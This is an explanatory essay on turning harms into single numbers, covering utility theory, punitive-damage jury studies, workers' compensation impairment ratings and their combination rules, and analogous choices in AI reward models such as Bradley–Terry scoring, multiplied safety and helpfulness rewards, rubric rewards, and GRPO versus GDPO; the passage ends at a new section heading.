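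If harms come in whole units, a single scale can give one strict priority over another, so that any death outranks any number of headaches. For example, n headaches could score n/(n + 1), with 1 added for each death. A million headaches would then score just under 1, and a death would always score at least 1. But the first headache would add 0.5 and the thousandth about 0.000001. Such a scale gets the order right but would be useless for paying compensation in proportion to harm.

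Few people give avoiding death absolute priority over avoiding lesser harms in their own lives. Someone who drives to a pharmacy for headache tablets accepts a tiny risk of dying on the road. The priority is more plausible when one person would die so that many others could avoid headaches, and any score that adds up harm across many people must cover that case.

### Harms that nobody can compare

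Completeness looks harmless, but philosophers have an objection to it called the small-improvement argument. Imagine a worker who has to say which is worse, losing the sense of smell or losing the ability to kneel. After careful thought, the worker finds neither one worse. Now make the first harm slightly worse by adding a small scar behind the ear. If the two original harms were exactly equal, losing smell and gaining the scar would have to be worse than losing the ability to kneel. Yet the worker may still find neither worse. It seems to follow that the original harms were not equal either, and completeness fails. (The usual version makes a good option slightly better, hence the name.)

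One reply is that the worker doesn't know which harm is worse. Someone looking at two large jars of beans may be unable to tell which holds more, even after a bean is added to the first, although each jar holds a definite number. A worker who had a complete ranking of harms but only a dim understanding of it would give the same puzzled answers, so the puzzlement does not prove that the harms are incomparable.

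The reply works up to a point, but a question about the number of beans can be settled by counting them. Nobody has proposed what to count to settle whether the sense of smell or the ability to kneel matters more, so a defender of completeness has to believe in a fact that no one knows how to discover. Officials can avoid the dispute because they have to pay both workers something. They can rate both conditions at 3% and treat the equal ratings as a decision about payment. The problem arises when a reader later takes the ratings as a finding that the two harms are equally bad.

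### From a ranking to a quantity

A state that pays by the percentage needs more than a ranking. Texas pays twice as much for a 10% rating as for a 5% rating, which makes sense only if the distances between ratings mean something. The standard way to give them meaning is to use judgments about gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires these judgments to be complete and transitive and to satisfy independence and a version of continuity suited to gambles.

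Independence requires that if losing a leg is worse than losing an arm, then an even chance of losing a leg or going blind is worse than an even chance of losing an arm or going blind. The shared chance of blindness must not affect the order. Continuity requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which a gamble with chance p of A and 1 − p of C is exactly as bad as B. A person who would not accept any chance of death, however small, to avoid a headache violates continuity.

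When judgments meet all four conditions, there is a score for which the badness of a gamble equals its average:

h(gamble) = p₁h(A₁) + p₂h(A₂) + …

Only the scale's zero and unit are then arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If zero means no impairment, a back injury rated 10% is twice as bad as one rated 5% in the sense that having the 5% injury for certain is exactly as bad as an even chance of the 10% injury or no injury. The sixth edition does not describe how its experts derived their numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had any such comparison in mind.

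Bowling and colleagues wanted to know what else a goal must satisfy before an AI system can pursue it through rewards. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. The four conditions guarantee a score for a whole sequence of events. They do not guarantee a reward that depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues proved that a fifth condition is also needed. Suppose a step t comes before either of two later sequences, A or B. Then, with u as the score (higher is better here),

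u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two later sequences, but it must not reverse their order.

A simple goal such as "warn the user exactly once" breaks this condition, because a warning in the second message is good if the first message had none and bad if it had one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that step-by-step rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks. Developers can often avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on a record of earlier steps. A reward model that reads the whole conversation before scoring an answer has such a record, so the fifth condition matters less for chatbots than for systems rewarded at each step of a long task.

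The continuity condition matters more for safety. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard limit on a second score can violate both independence and continuity, since an option just inside the limit beats every option just outside it. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that in a weighted sum of scores, a high score for one quality can hide a severe violation of another. A large penalty partly fixes this. If helpfulness can add at most 10 points, no answer can be helpful enough to offset an 11-point penalty. But a 1% chance of that penalty lowers the average score by only 0.11 points, which a slightly more helpful answer can offset.

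### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

People whose judgments are perfectly consistent may still be unable to report them as numbers. The best-known evidence comes from research on punitive damages, which American juries add to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant. For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four cases, the severity of the injury, which gave 28 versions in all. Participants were to assume the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

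One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and a second rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The third named an amount in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 responses to a case at random and taking the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated it with fresh draws, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second set of juries perfectly reproduced the pattern of the first.

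| What the simulated juries judged | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0–6) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment (0–6) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases in almost the same order of deserved punishment, but the dollar verdicts varied widely. In the case rated most deserving of punishment, the median award was $2 million, but the simulated juries' awards ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million, even excluding the most extreme.

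Dollar amounts have a meaningful zero and no upper limit. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) notes that scales of this type are known to produce erratic answers. Psychologists who ask people to rate the loudness of sounds usually supply a reference, called a modulus, such as "call this tone 5", but jurors get none for outrage. Without a modulus, each person invents a unit. One listener might call a tone 10 and a louder one 25, while another calls them 200 and 500. Both rate the second tone 2.5 times as loud as the first, but one listener's numbers are 20 times the other's.

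Sunstein and colleagues tested a remedy in which juries only rated punishment, and a formula the researchers had worked out converted the ratings into dollars. They took the median dollar award of everyone who had judged a case as the community's view. In 25 of the 28 versions, this method came closer to that view than juries that named dollars themselves. In the typical case, the error was more than twice as large when juries named dollars.

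The contrast is partly arithmetic, because a few enormous awards can dominate a correlation in dollars, while nobody can give an enormous answer on a scale that stops at 6. The researchers accept that the logarithms of awards are fairly predictable, but reply that defendants have to pay in dollars. Their participants also read short summaries and never met, though discussion does not seem to make awards less erratic. In later experiments with more than 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that deliberation made large awards larger and small awards smaller. Exxon paid for the original study, and large companies have an interest in the finding that punitive awards are erratic.

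Impairment schedules already have roughly the design that these results support. Doctors rate impairments on a scale with fixed ends, and a legislature sets how the ratings convert into money. But every case in the study involved a customer injured by a company's product, so participants were comparing harms of the same kind. Sunstein and colleagues warn that the agreement might not extend to other areas of law, and their results don't show whether people could place a defective product and a racist firing on the same scale.

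They also found that people who saw a case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of the scale, and spread their ratings further apart when they could compare cases. The AMA Guides had a related problem with isolated judgments. An editor quoted by Spieler said that most chapters of the fifth edition went up to 100%, although the book treats 100% as close to death. The sixth edition's editors lowered the top rating for lung disease from 100% to 65%, and made similar cuts for many other organs. Spieler objected that near-death is the wrong upper end for a scale that states use to pay workers, because it lowers the rating of anyone who can still wash and dress but can no longer hold a job.

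### How a reward model builds its scale

AI developers mostly avoid asking judges for numbers. A judge who only has to pick the better of two answers needs no modulus, and the developers work out the numbers afterwards. The formula given earlier, which links scores to choices, is called the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it turns P, the share of judges who prefer A to B, into a distance between scores:

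r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

Suppose judges compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, 100 times. They prefer A to B 75 times, which implies a score gap of ln(75/25), or 1.10, and B to C 60 times, which implies a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41. With C at 0, B scores 0.41 and A about 1.50. These scores predict that judges will prefer A to C about 82% of the time. If they do so only 70 times, no three scores can match all the results, so the fitting algorithm computes the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. These are about 1.08 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C.

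| Comparison | Judges' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 55% |
| A over C | 70% | 75% |

The fitted scores are complete and transitive because they are numbers, so these properties are no evidence that the judges' preferences were complete or transitive. If the judges had preferred the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, the algorithm would still have returned three scores. Likewise, a judge who finds two answers incomparable usually has to pick one anyway, and if such judges split evenly, the two answers get the same score.

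The distances between Bradley–Terry scores also reflect how reliably judges prefer one answer to another, rather than how severe a fault is. Suppose 95 of 100 judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. In another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but only 60 of 100 judges notice and choose the other. The gap is 2.94 for the spelling mistake and 0.41 for the dose, so a trivial fault that almost everyone sees can lower a score more than a serious one that many people miss. If all the judges agree, the formula gives an infinite gap, and developers have to limit the scores by other means.

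Some methods use more information. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes training on individual scores and on rankings of several answers as well as on pairs, and one method that accounts for how strongly judges prefer the winner. This last method could separate the dangerous dose from the spelling mistake if the judges notice the danger. But they would have to rate how strong their preferences are, and the simulated juries did this badly when they had to answer in dollars.

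### Judges with different criteria

The spelling example assumes that all the judges are looking for the same thing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when judges are looking for different things. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the judge's income or understanding of the instructions. It proves that a reward model fitted to the pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance for every pair to be compared, and a model that can give any answer any score.

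Suppose judges rank three replies to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller: a blunt reply that gives only the number, a reply that gives the number with a warning, and a refusal. 60% of the judges care about directness and rank them blunt, warning, refusal. The other 40% care about safety and rank them warning, refusal, blunt. They put the refusal below the warning because they think a refusal leaves the user guessing.

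The blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for an average of 60%. The reply with a warning wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the reply with a warning highest, although most judges prefer the blunt one. If the developers had left out the refusal, which no judge put first, the blunt reply would have scored highest.

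Many people would welcome the warning as a compromise, but the outcome doesn't depend on how dangerous an overdose is. Judges can also manipulate it. If those who like directness pretended to rank the warning last, its average would fall to 40% and the blunt reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges have an incentive to misreport in this way.

Their main example is a college admissions chatbot whose developers ask students which answers they find helpful. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to each of the 20% who need it and takes 1 point from each of the others in wasted time. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, so including it is better on average. But when students simply choose between answers with and without the information,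 80% choose the answer without it, and the reward model learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data, because the choices record who prefers what but not how much each person cares. The two rankings agree when the hidden influences affect all answers in the same random way. The average is not always the better guide, because a few people with extreme preferences can influence it greatly. An expert panel has a similar problem when its members rate different things without saying so, but they can discover this by talking to each other.

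The researchers then looked for the effect in a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. In half of the comparisons, judges had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the pooled data has no information about which question the judge was answering. The researchers tested reward models on ordinary requests and on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful response above a safe one in 3.7% of cases, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary requests. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices picked the more helpful answer 72.6% of the time, but it preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of cases. The pooled model picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time and preferred the harmful response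 in 25.1% of cases.

The pooled score thus lost much of the protection against harmful responses while keeping most of the skill at judging helpfulness. The researchers' alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wider when judges used different criteria. It does this without needing a record of which question each judge answered. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced the pooled model's preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%.

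### Severity labels

Developers can also ask judges directly how serious a harm is. OpenAI's safe-completion training penalizes more serious violations more heavily, which depends on grading of this kind. Such grading may work well within one category, since participants in the punitive damages research agreed closely when they graded similar cases on a short scale.

Grading across categories is harder. Suppose one team labels insults from 1 to 4 and another labels weapons advice from 1 to 4. If each team uses its whole scale, the cruelest insult and the most complete bomb instructions both get a 4, and a training algorithm that uses only the label penalizes them equally. The AMA's chapters had the same problem when severe lung disease and near-death could both be rated 100%. The AMA's editors responded by lowering the maximum rating in many chapters. Developers could similarly cap insults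 at 2, or multiply each category's labels by a weight.

Another remedy would be to give every team the same reference cases. Teams could learn that a particular threat, a particular piece of medical misinformation and a particular set of lock-picking instructions all count as level 2, and grade their own material against them. Giving each judge a mix of categories might also help, if AI judges resemble the jurors who drew sharper distinctions once they had other cases in front of them. Both remedies need someone to decide first that the threat and the lock-picking instructions belong at the same level. Critics can dispute that decision if the developer writes it down, whereas a reward model trained on unexplained choices contains thousands of such comparisons that nobody knowingly made.

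## Combining several harms into one number

A worker who falls from a ladder may hurt a shoulder, a knee and the lower back. A schedule gives a percentage for each injury, but most compensation systems base payment on a single figure, so somebody has to combine them. Adding the ratings, the obvious method, can produce impossible totals. A worker rated 80% for one injury and 30% for another would be 110% impaired.

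### The Combined Values Chart

The AMA Guides apply a second rating only to what the first injury left. A 30% impairment leaves 70% of the person. If the second injury rates 20%, it takes a fifth of that 70%, which is 14 points, and the total is 44%. With the two ratings a and b as fractions, the total is

a + b(1 − a) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The right-hand side multiplies the shares that the two injuries leave and subtracts the product from the whole. The product can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed 100%. An 80% injury leaves 20%, and a 30% injury takes 30% of that, or 6 points, for a total of 86%. The Guides print the answers in a table called the Combined Values Chart. LexisNexis' *California* (2014), an article for lawyers, gives the same two results and calls the mathematics "a bit odd".

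For three or more injuries, the multiplication continues. The order would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but doctors round at each step, so the order can change the result. Ratings of 35%, 15% and 5% come to 48% if the doctor starts with the largest and 47% if the doctor starts with the smallest. According to *Combining Values Chart*, the sixth edition requires doctors to start with the largest.

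The formula assumes that each injury affects activities independently of the other. Suppose daily life consists of 100 equally important activities, and one injury stops 30 of them while another stops 20. If the injuries stop entirely different activities, the person loses 50, and adding is correct. If the second injury stops only activities that the first already stopped, the person loses 30. The chart's answer, 44, is correct if both injuries stop the same 6 activities, which is the expected overlap when the injuries are independent.

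The chart estimates the overlap only from the size of the ratings. It gives the same 44% for injuries to a shoulder and an elbow on one arm as for injuries to a shoulder and an ear. The combined rating is also never higher than the sum of the separate ratings, so it can't account for one injury making another worse.

In a passage quoted by Casey (2024), in *California*, the fifth edition of the Guides acknowledges that "a scientific formula has not been established" for combining impairments. It gives blindness and the loss of use of both hands as an example of two impairments that could do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. A blind person relies on touch to read and find things. The passage also mentions adding, subtracting or multiplying ratings, depending on how the impairments affect daily activities.

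Casey, a former member of California's Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, goes too far in arguing that the chart exists to keep ratings below 100% and has nothing to do with accuracy. A bad back and a bad knee both make it hard to climb stairs, so adding their ratings would count that difficulty twice. But nobody has shown that the overlap usually equals the amount the formula deducts.

The combined values chart adds two ratings and then subtracts their product. This deduction hardly matters for mild injuries. Two 5% ratings combine to 9.75%, which rounds to 10%, the same as their sum. Two 50% ratings combine to 75%, which is 25 points below their sum, so people with serious injuries have the most to gain from challenging the chart.

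### Two hip replacements in California

Richard Kite, a forklift operator, needed both hips replaced because of his work. Each hip was rated 20% impaired. Combining the ratings with the chart gives 36%, while adding them gives 40%. The examining doctor recommended adding the ratings because the two injuries had a "synergistic effect". The judge agreed, reasoning that a person with one bad limb can compensate with the other, but Kite could not. The appeals board upheld the decision, and in 2013 a higher court declined to review it.

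Lawyers came to use "Kite" as shorthand for adding impairment ratings. But the Kite decision was not binding, and results depended largely on how well each doctor explained their opinion, according to Sullivan on Comp's *WCAB Issues En Banc Decision Regarding Application of Kite*.

Departing from the table was an older idea, and it had not always helped workers. In a 1976 case that LexisNexis describes, a mechanic had ratings of 69% for a knee and 56% for the chest. California's table at the time would have combined these into 92%, but the judge decided that a limit to sedentary work, rated at 77%, described the man better. The schedule in force then called the table only a guide. The 2005 schedule dropped those words, and Casey reports that in 2018 an appeals court criticized the board, in a footnote, for still relying on them.

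The California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board set a binding rule in June 2024, in *Vigil v. County of Kern*. Sammy Vigil, a maintenance painter, had had both hips replaced. His doctor rated each hip at 15% and testified that adding the ratings was reasonable because a person with two bad hips has "significantly more limitations" than a person with one. A judge added the hip ratings, combined the total with the rating for a back injury, and found 68% permanent disability.

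Under the board's rule, a worker who wants to add ratings must first show how each impairment affects activities of daily living, such as dressing, traveling and sleeping. The worker must then show either that the impairments limit different activities, or that they limit the same activities and make each other's effects worse. The board's example of the second case was someone with two injured hands trying to button a shirt. The board sent Vigil's case back because his doctor had not discussed daily activities. It also wrote that the word "synergy" has no special effect, and that lawyers should ask doctors to explain their reasoning.

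Neither method gives a rating above the sum of the separate ratings. That is right for injuries that limit different activities. But the board used a dictionary definition of synergy, which is a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. If two injured hands meet that definition, adding their ratings still understates the harm.

The new rule has not made these cases easy to prove. In *Thomas v. California Department of Forestry*, a 2026 case before the California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board, a firefighter had heart disease, injuries to the neck, lower back and a shoulder, and surgical scars. After adjustment for occupation and age, the five ratings were 40%, 20%, 18%, 18% and 16%. They come to 73% when combined and 112% when added, and the firefighter claimed 100%.

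One doctor saw no overlap because the heart, the skeleton and the skin are different organs. The other found that the heart disease and the orthopedic injuries both limited walking and standing, yet called their effects "complementary but independent". The board held that neither doctor had explained how the impairments interacted in daily life, and sent the case back for more medical evidence. The 27-point gap is much wider than the four-point gap in Kite, partly because this case involves more injuries and partly because California adjusts each rating before combining them. The heart disease rating, for example, rose from 20% to 40% before the chart was applied.

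In *Vigil and the CVC* (August 2026), Feinberg and Rassp, a physician and a workers' compensation judge writing in a personal capacity, advise doctors on how to apply the rule. They stress that the chart remains the default, even for paired limbs. They say a doctor should identify each impairment, list the activities it affects, decide whether the effects are separate, duplicated or amplified, and explain which method is most accurate. Some ratings may be added and others combined. A high total is not in itself a reason to go back to the chart.

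The advice includes two model paragraphs about a shoulder and elbow on the same arm, one for combining the ratings and one for adding them. Both list the same activities, including reaching, lifting and carrying. In the first, the worker compensates by using the other arm and pacing tasks, and in the second, the worker can't compensate within the injured arm, but both could be true of one person. Each paragraph also compares the worker's functioning with the level the chart supposedly predicts, but the chart gives only a percentage. The doctor has to estimate how well a worker with that percentage should be able to reach or lift, so two careful doctors could examine the same arm and choose different methods.

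### Rounding at the VA

The VA uses the same formula, then rounds the result to the nearest 10%, rounding up totals that end in 5. Its regulation describes a veteran with a 60% disability as 40% "efficient". A further 30% disability leaves 70% of that 40%, or 28%, so the veteran is 72% disabled and receives the payment for 70%. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), disabilities of 50% and 30% combine to 65%, which becomes 70%.

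Because of rounding, the same additional injury can raise one veteran's payment and leave another's unchanged. If the veteran at 65% develops a further condition rated 10%, the total rises to 69% and the payment stays at the 70% rate. The same condition takes the veteran at 72% to 75%, which rounds up to 80%, so the payment rises from the 70% rate to the 80% rate.

For injuries to both arms or both legs, the VA combines the two ratings and then adds a tenth of the result, an adjustment called the bilateral factor. It would raise the rating for Kite's hips from 36% to 39.6%, almost exactly what California reached by addition. The VA makes this adjustment without asking a doctor to explain how one limb affects the other, which is quicker and more predictable. But a veteran whose injuries do not interact gets the same percentage increase as one whose injuries do.

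The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Exceptions to Applying the Bilateral Factor in VA Disability Calculations* (2023) describes how the bonus could lower a veteran's rating. Suppose a veteran's other disabilities combine to 93%, and two paired limbs are rated 10% each. With the bonus, the limbs count as 21%, the total is 94%, and the veteran is paid at 90%. Without it, 93% and the first 10% combine to 93.7%, which rounds to 94%. Adding the second 10% by the same method gives 94.6%, which rounds to 95% and then to 100%.

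Rounding caused the lower rating, although the agency blamed the bilateral factor. In exact arithmetic, the total is 94.46% with the factor's bonus and 94.33% without it, so the bonus helps slightly, as intended, and both totals round to 90%. The veteran reaches 100% without the bonus only because that method rounds up one more time.

The VA kept the rounding rule but told its staff to exclude a limb from the bonus whenever that produces a higher rating. It also raised the affected veterans' ratings without waiting for claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2023) made the exception final in December 2023. The change is generous and easy to administer, but it lets some veterans receive higher ratings because of how the numbers are rounded.

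### A median and a total in New South Wales

New South Wales rates psychiatric injury on its Psychiatric Impairment Rating Scale, without adding percentages or multiplying what is left. A psychiatrist grades six areas of life from 1 (no deficit, or a minor one) to 5 (total impairment). The areas are self-care, social and recreational activities, travel, relationships, concentration, and employability.

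*A Report on the Ratings of Psychiatrists* (Athanasou, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The psychiatrist finds the median and the total of the six grades, then looks up both in an official conversion table. The median determines a band of percentages, and the total determines the percentage within that band.

| Median grade | Whole person impairment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3% |
| 2 | 4–10% |
| 3 | 11–30% |
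| 4 | 31–60% |
| 5 | 61–100% |

Mondaq's *Injuries at work aren't always physical* gives an example with six grades of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 3, so the rating must fall between 11% and 30%. The grades total 19, which the conversion table converts to 24%. Western Australia uses the same kind of scale, and the official form in WorkCover WA's *Permanent Impairment Assessment* (2024) has boxes for the six grades, the median, the total and the final percentage.

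One extreme grade has little effect on a median. This limits the effect of a psychiatrist exaggerating one area, but it also hides a real and severe impairment in one area. Suppose a worker has five grades of 2 and a 5 for employability, meaning that the illness has ended any prospect of work. The median is 2, so the rating cannot exceed 10%. A second worker with three grades of 2 and three of 3 has the same total, 15. The median is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the rating is at least 11%, although no area is worse than moderate.

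The first worker's pattern is plausible. Athanasou examined 55 cases rated by 30 psychiatrists, and employability was the only area in which anyone received a 5. Its average grade was 3.44, while no other area averaged above 2.8. The sample is small and includes only people whose claims had already gone to a psychiatrist. Still, the severe grades appeared in the area closest to lost wages, and a single severe grade can have no effect on the median. The difference between bands can also determine whether a worker passes a threshold for benefits.

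### Sums, products and minimums in AI training

Developers who score AI answers on several qualities also have to combine the scores, and some ways of combining them let a high score for one quality hide a serious fault in another. Suppose a user asks for the exact electrical settings to ignite a firework remotely, which could be used in a professional display or a bomb. Graders score four possible answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s).

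| Answer | h | s | Weighted sum (0.6h + 0.4s) | Product (h × s) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact settings | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Settings with some details removed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| General advice on safety and permits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refusal that suggests whom to ask | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three rules rank the general advice first. But the weighted sum ranks the exact settings above the refusal, even though the exact settings have the lowest possible safety score. A heavier weight on safety would correct this case, but with any fixed weights, some gain in helpfulness still offsets some loss of safety.

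The product and the minimum both put the exact settings last, but they also rank the partly censored settings above the refusal. Neither prevents a moderate violation from scoring higher than a safe but less helpful answer. The minimum gives an answer its worst score, so developers can use it only if they are willing to treat 0.4 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness as equally bad. The product doesn't need that comparison, because halving every safety score would halve every product and leave the order the same. Under the minimum, training also can't raise an answer's score by improving anything except its weakest quality, which is a serious drawback when there are ten qualities to improve.

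OpenAI chose to multiply scores in its safe-completions training, which it used for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues write that one reward model scores helpfulness (h), another scores safety (s), and the reward is h × s. A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between.

Multiplying an answer's helpfulness and safety scores to get its reward combines shortfalls in the same way that the Combined Values Chart combines impairments. If an answer falls 30% short of full helpfulness and 20% short of full safety, its reward is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The combined shortfall is 44%, the same figure that the chart gives for injuries of 30% and 20%. Under both rules, once one loss is total, other losses make no difference. A second injury adds nothing to a 100% impairment, and an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful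 it is.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores prevents high helpfulness from hiding a severe violation. But all severe violations then get a reward of 0, so training does not favor a dangerous firework recipe over a nerve gas recipe. A perfectly safe answer with no helpfulness also gets 0. OpenAI reduces this second problem by counting indirect help. A refusal can get a high helpfulness score if the model explains why it is refusing and offers a useful alternative, so the model can still earn a reward when it must not do what the user asked.

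Yuan and colleagues compared this training with the older comply-or-refuse kind, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and four answers to each. Among models that differed only in their safety training, the new method gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. It also made the model more helpful and its remaining violations less severe. We can't attribute these gains to the product alone, because the new method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before the reward stage. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that, like OpenAI's, trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

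### Multiplying scores that have no ceiling

A product needs scores with a real zero, and the usual reward models don't provide one. Their scores can be negative, and multiplying two negative scores would make a doubly bad answer look good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early solution. For each quality, developers choose a reference answer that is just good enough. For harmlessness it might be "I can't answer that." The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between an answer's reward r and the reference's reward into σ(r − r_ref), the probability that a judge would prefer the answer. The developers multiply these probabilities or, equivalently, add their logarithms:

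u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + ln σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

The product estimates the probability that the answer is good enough in every respect. Suppose a balanced answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while a lopsided answer has 45% on one and 99% on the other. If developers add the raw rewards, the two answers tie at 4.39 points above the references. With the transform, the balanced answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the lopsided answer scores 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so the balanced answer wins.

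The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the total can never be higher than its lowest term. If an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmless enough, its total is at most −6.9, however helpful it is. If the chance is one in a million, the total is at most −13.8. Unlike OpenAI's product, which is 0 for every severe violation, this total keeps falling as the harmlessness score gets worse.

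The transform also reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to the raw reward, but only about 0.01 to the transformed one. In experiments on a small Google model with Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, Wang and colleagues found that adding the transformed rewards improved the two qualities together more than adding the raw rewards did.

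But the transform can't restore information that the rewards lack, so a dangerous dose that many judges overlook still lowers the score only slightly. Wang and colleagues also assume that, for a given answer, judgments about one quality are independent of judgments about the others. They need this assumption because separate scores contain no information about how qualities interact. For example, a confident tone improves a correct medical answer but makes a wrong one more dangerous. A developer who scores tone and accuracy separately and then merges the scores has the same problem as a doctor who rates each hip separately and then combines the ratings using the chart.

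### Rubric rewards

A rubric extends the weighted sum to a long list of criteria. The developer writes a checklist for a type of request, an AI grader marks which items an answer meets, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. Developers can keep the marked checklist to see later why an answer scored badly, which they could not tell from a reward model's single number.

The sum can still hide a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for questions about medicines gives one point for each of nine good qualities, such as plain language and a mention of side effects, and three points for a safe dose. An answer with all nine qualities and a lethal dose earns 9 of 12 points, or 75%. An answer with a safe dose that misses four of the qualities earns 8 of 12, or 67%, so training would favor the lethal answer. The safe dose would need at least ten points to outweigh all the other items combined,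 and more with each item added.

### When different results get the same training signal

A training algorithm can also discard distinctions in the scores. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's total reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer.

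*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how normalizing summed rewards can hide differences between them. If one answer fails two pass-or-fail tests and another passes one of them, their totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the average from each total and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer instead passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. Training therefore reinforces the second answer equally in both cases.

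Their alternative, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each test and adds them. Passing one test gives a total of 0.71, as before, but passing both gives 1.41. A final step rescales the totals across a larger batch so that they don't grow with the number of tests.

The change can distinguish a dangerous answer from safe ones with the same total. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, eight useful and eight useless, and all are safe except one of the useful ones. If an answer gets one point for usefulness and one for safety, the dangerous answer totals 1, the same as each useless but safe answer, so GRPO treats them alike. Under GDPO, before the final rescaling, the dangerous answer gets −2.78 and the useless answers get −0.72.

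But the dangerous answer's penalty is large because danger is rare in this group, no matter what the danger is. If all eight useful answers had been dangerous, the advantages for usefulness and safety would have canceled, and every answer would have received 0. Training would then not have discouraged the model from being useful only in dangerous ways. Liu and colleagues present a similar three-answer case as one where GDPO could tell the answers apart, but with equal weights the advantages cancel there too. A heavier weight on safety would break the tie, but it would not help if all 16 answers were dangerous, because none would be less safe than the group's average.

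In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. A small model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also uses GDPO, to train a model that searches for information. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites requests for image generators, where an AI grader scores several test points, much as it would with a rubric.

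Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often had little effect. They rewarded a model for solving competition mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers short. Brevity was much easier to learn, so the model learned it first, and correctness suffered. Halving the weight on brevity barely changed how often answers ran too long, and only cutting it to a quarter made a clear difference.

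Giving the reward for brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on problems from AIME, a contest for strong high school students, from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, but that was still far below the 85.6% before any of this training.

None of these experiments involved harmful answers, but a developer could apply the same condition to safety and reward helpfulness only when the safety score reaches a set level. An answer that barely reached that level would get the full reward for its helpfulness, so the developer would have to decide how much harm to accept there.

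## Testing whether ratings agree and track real losses

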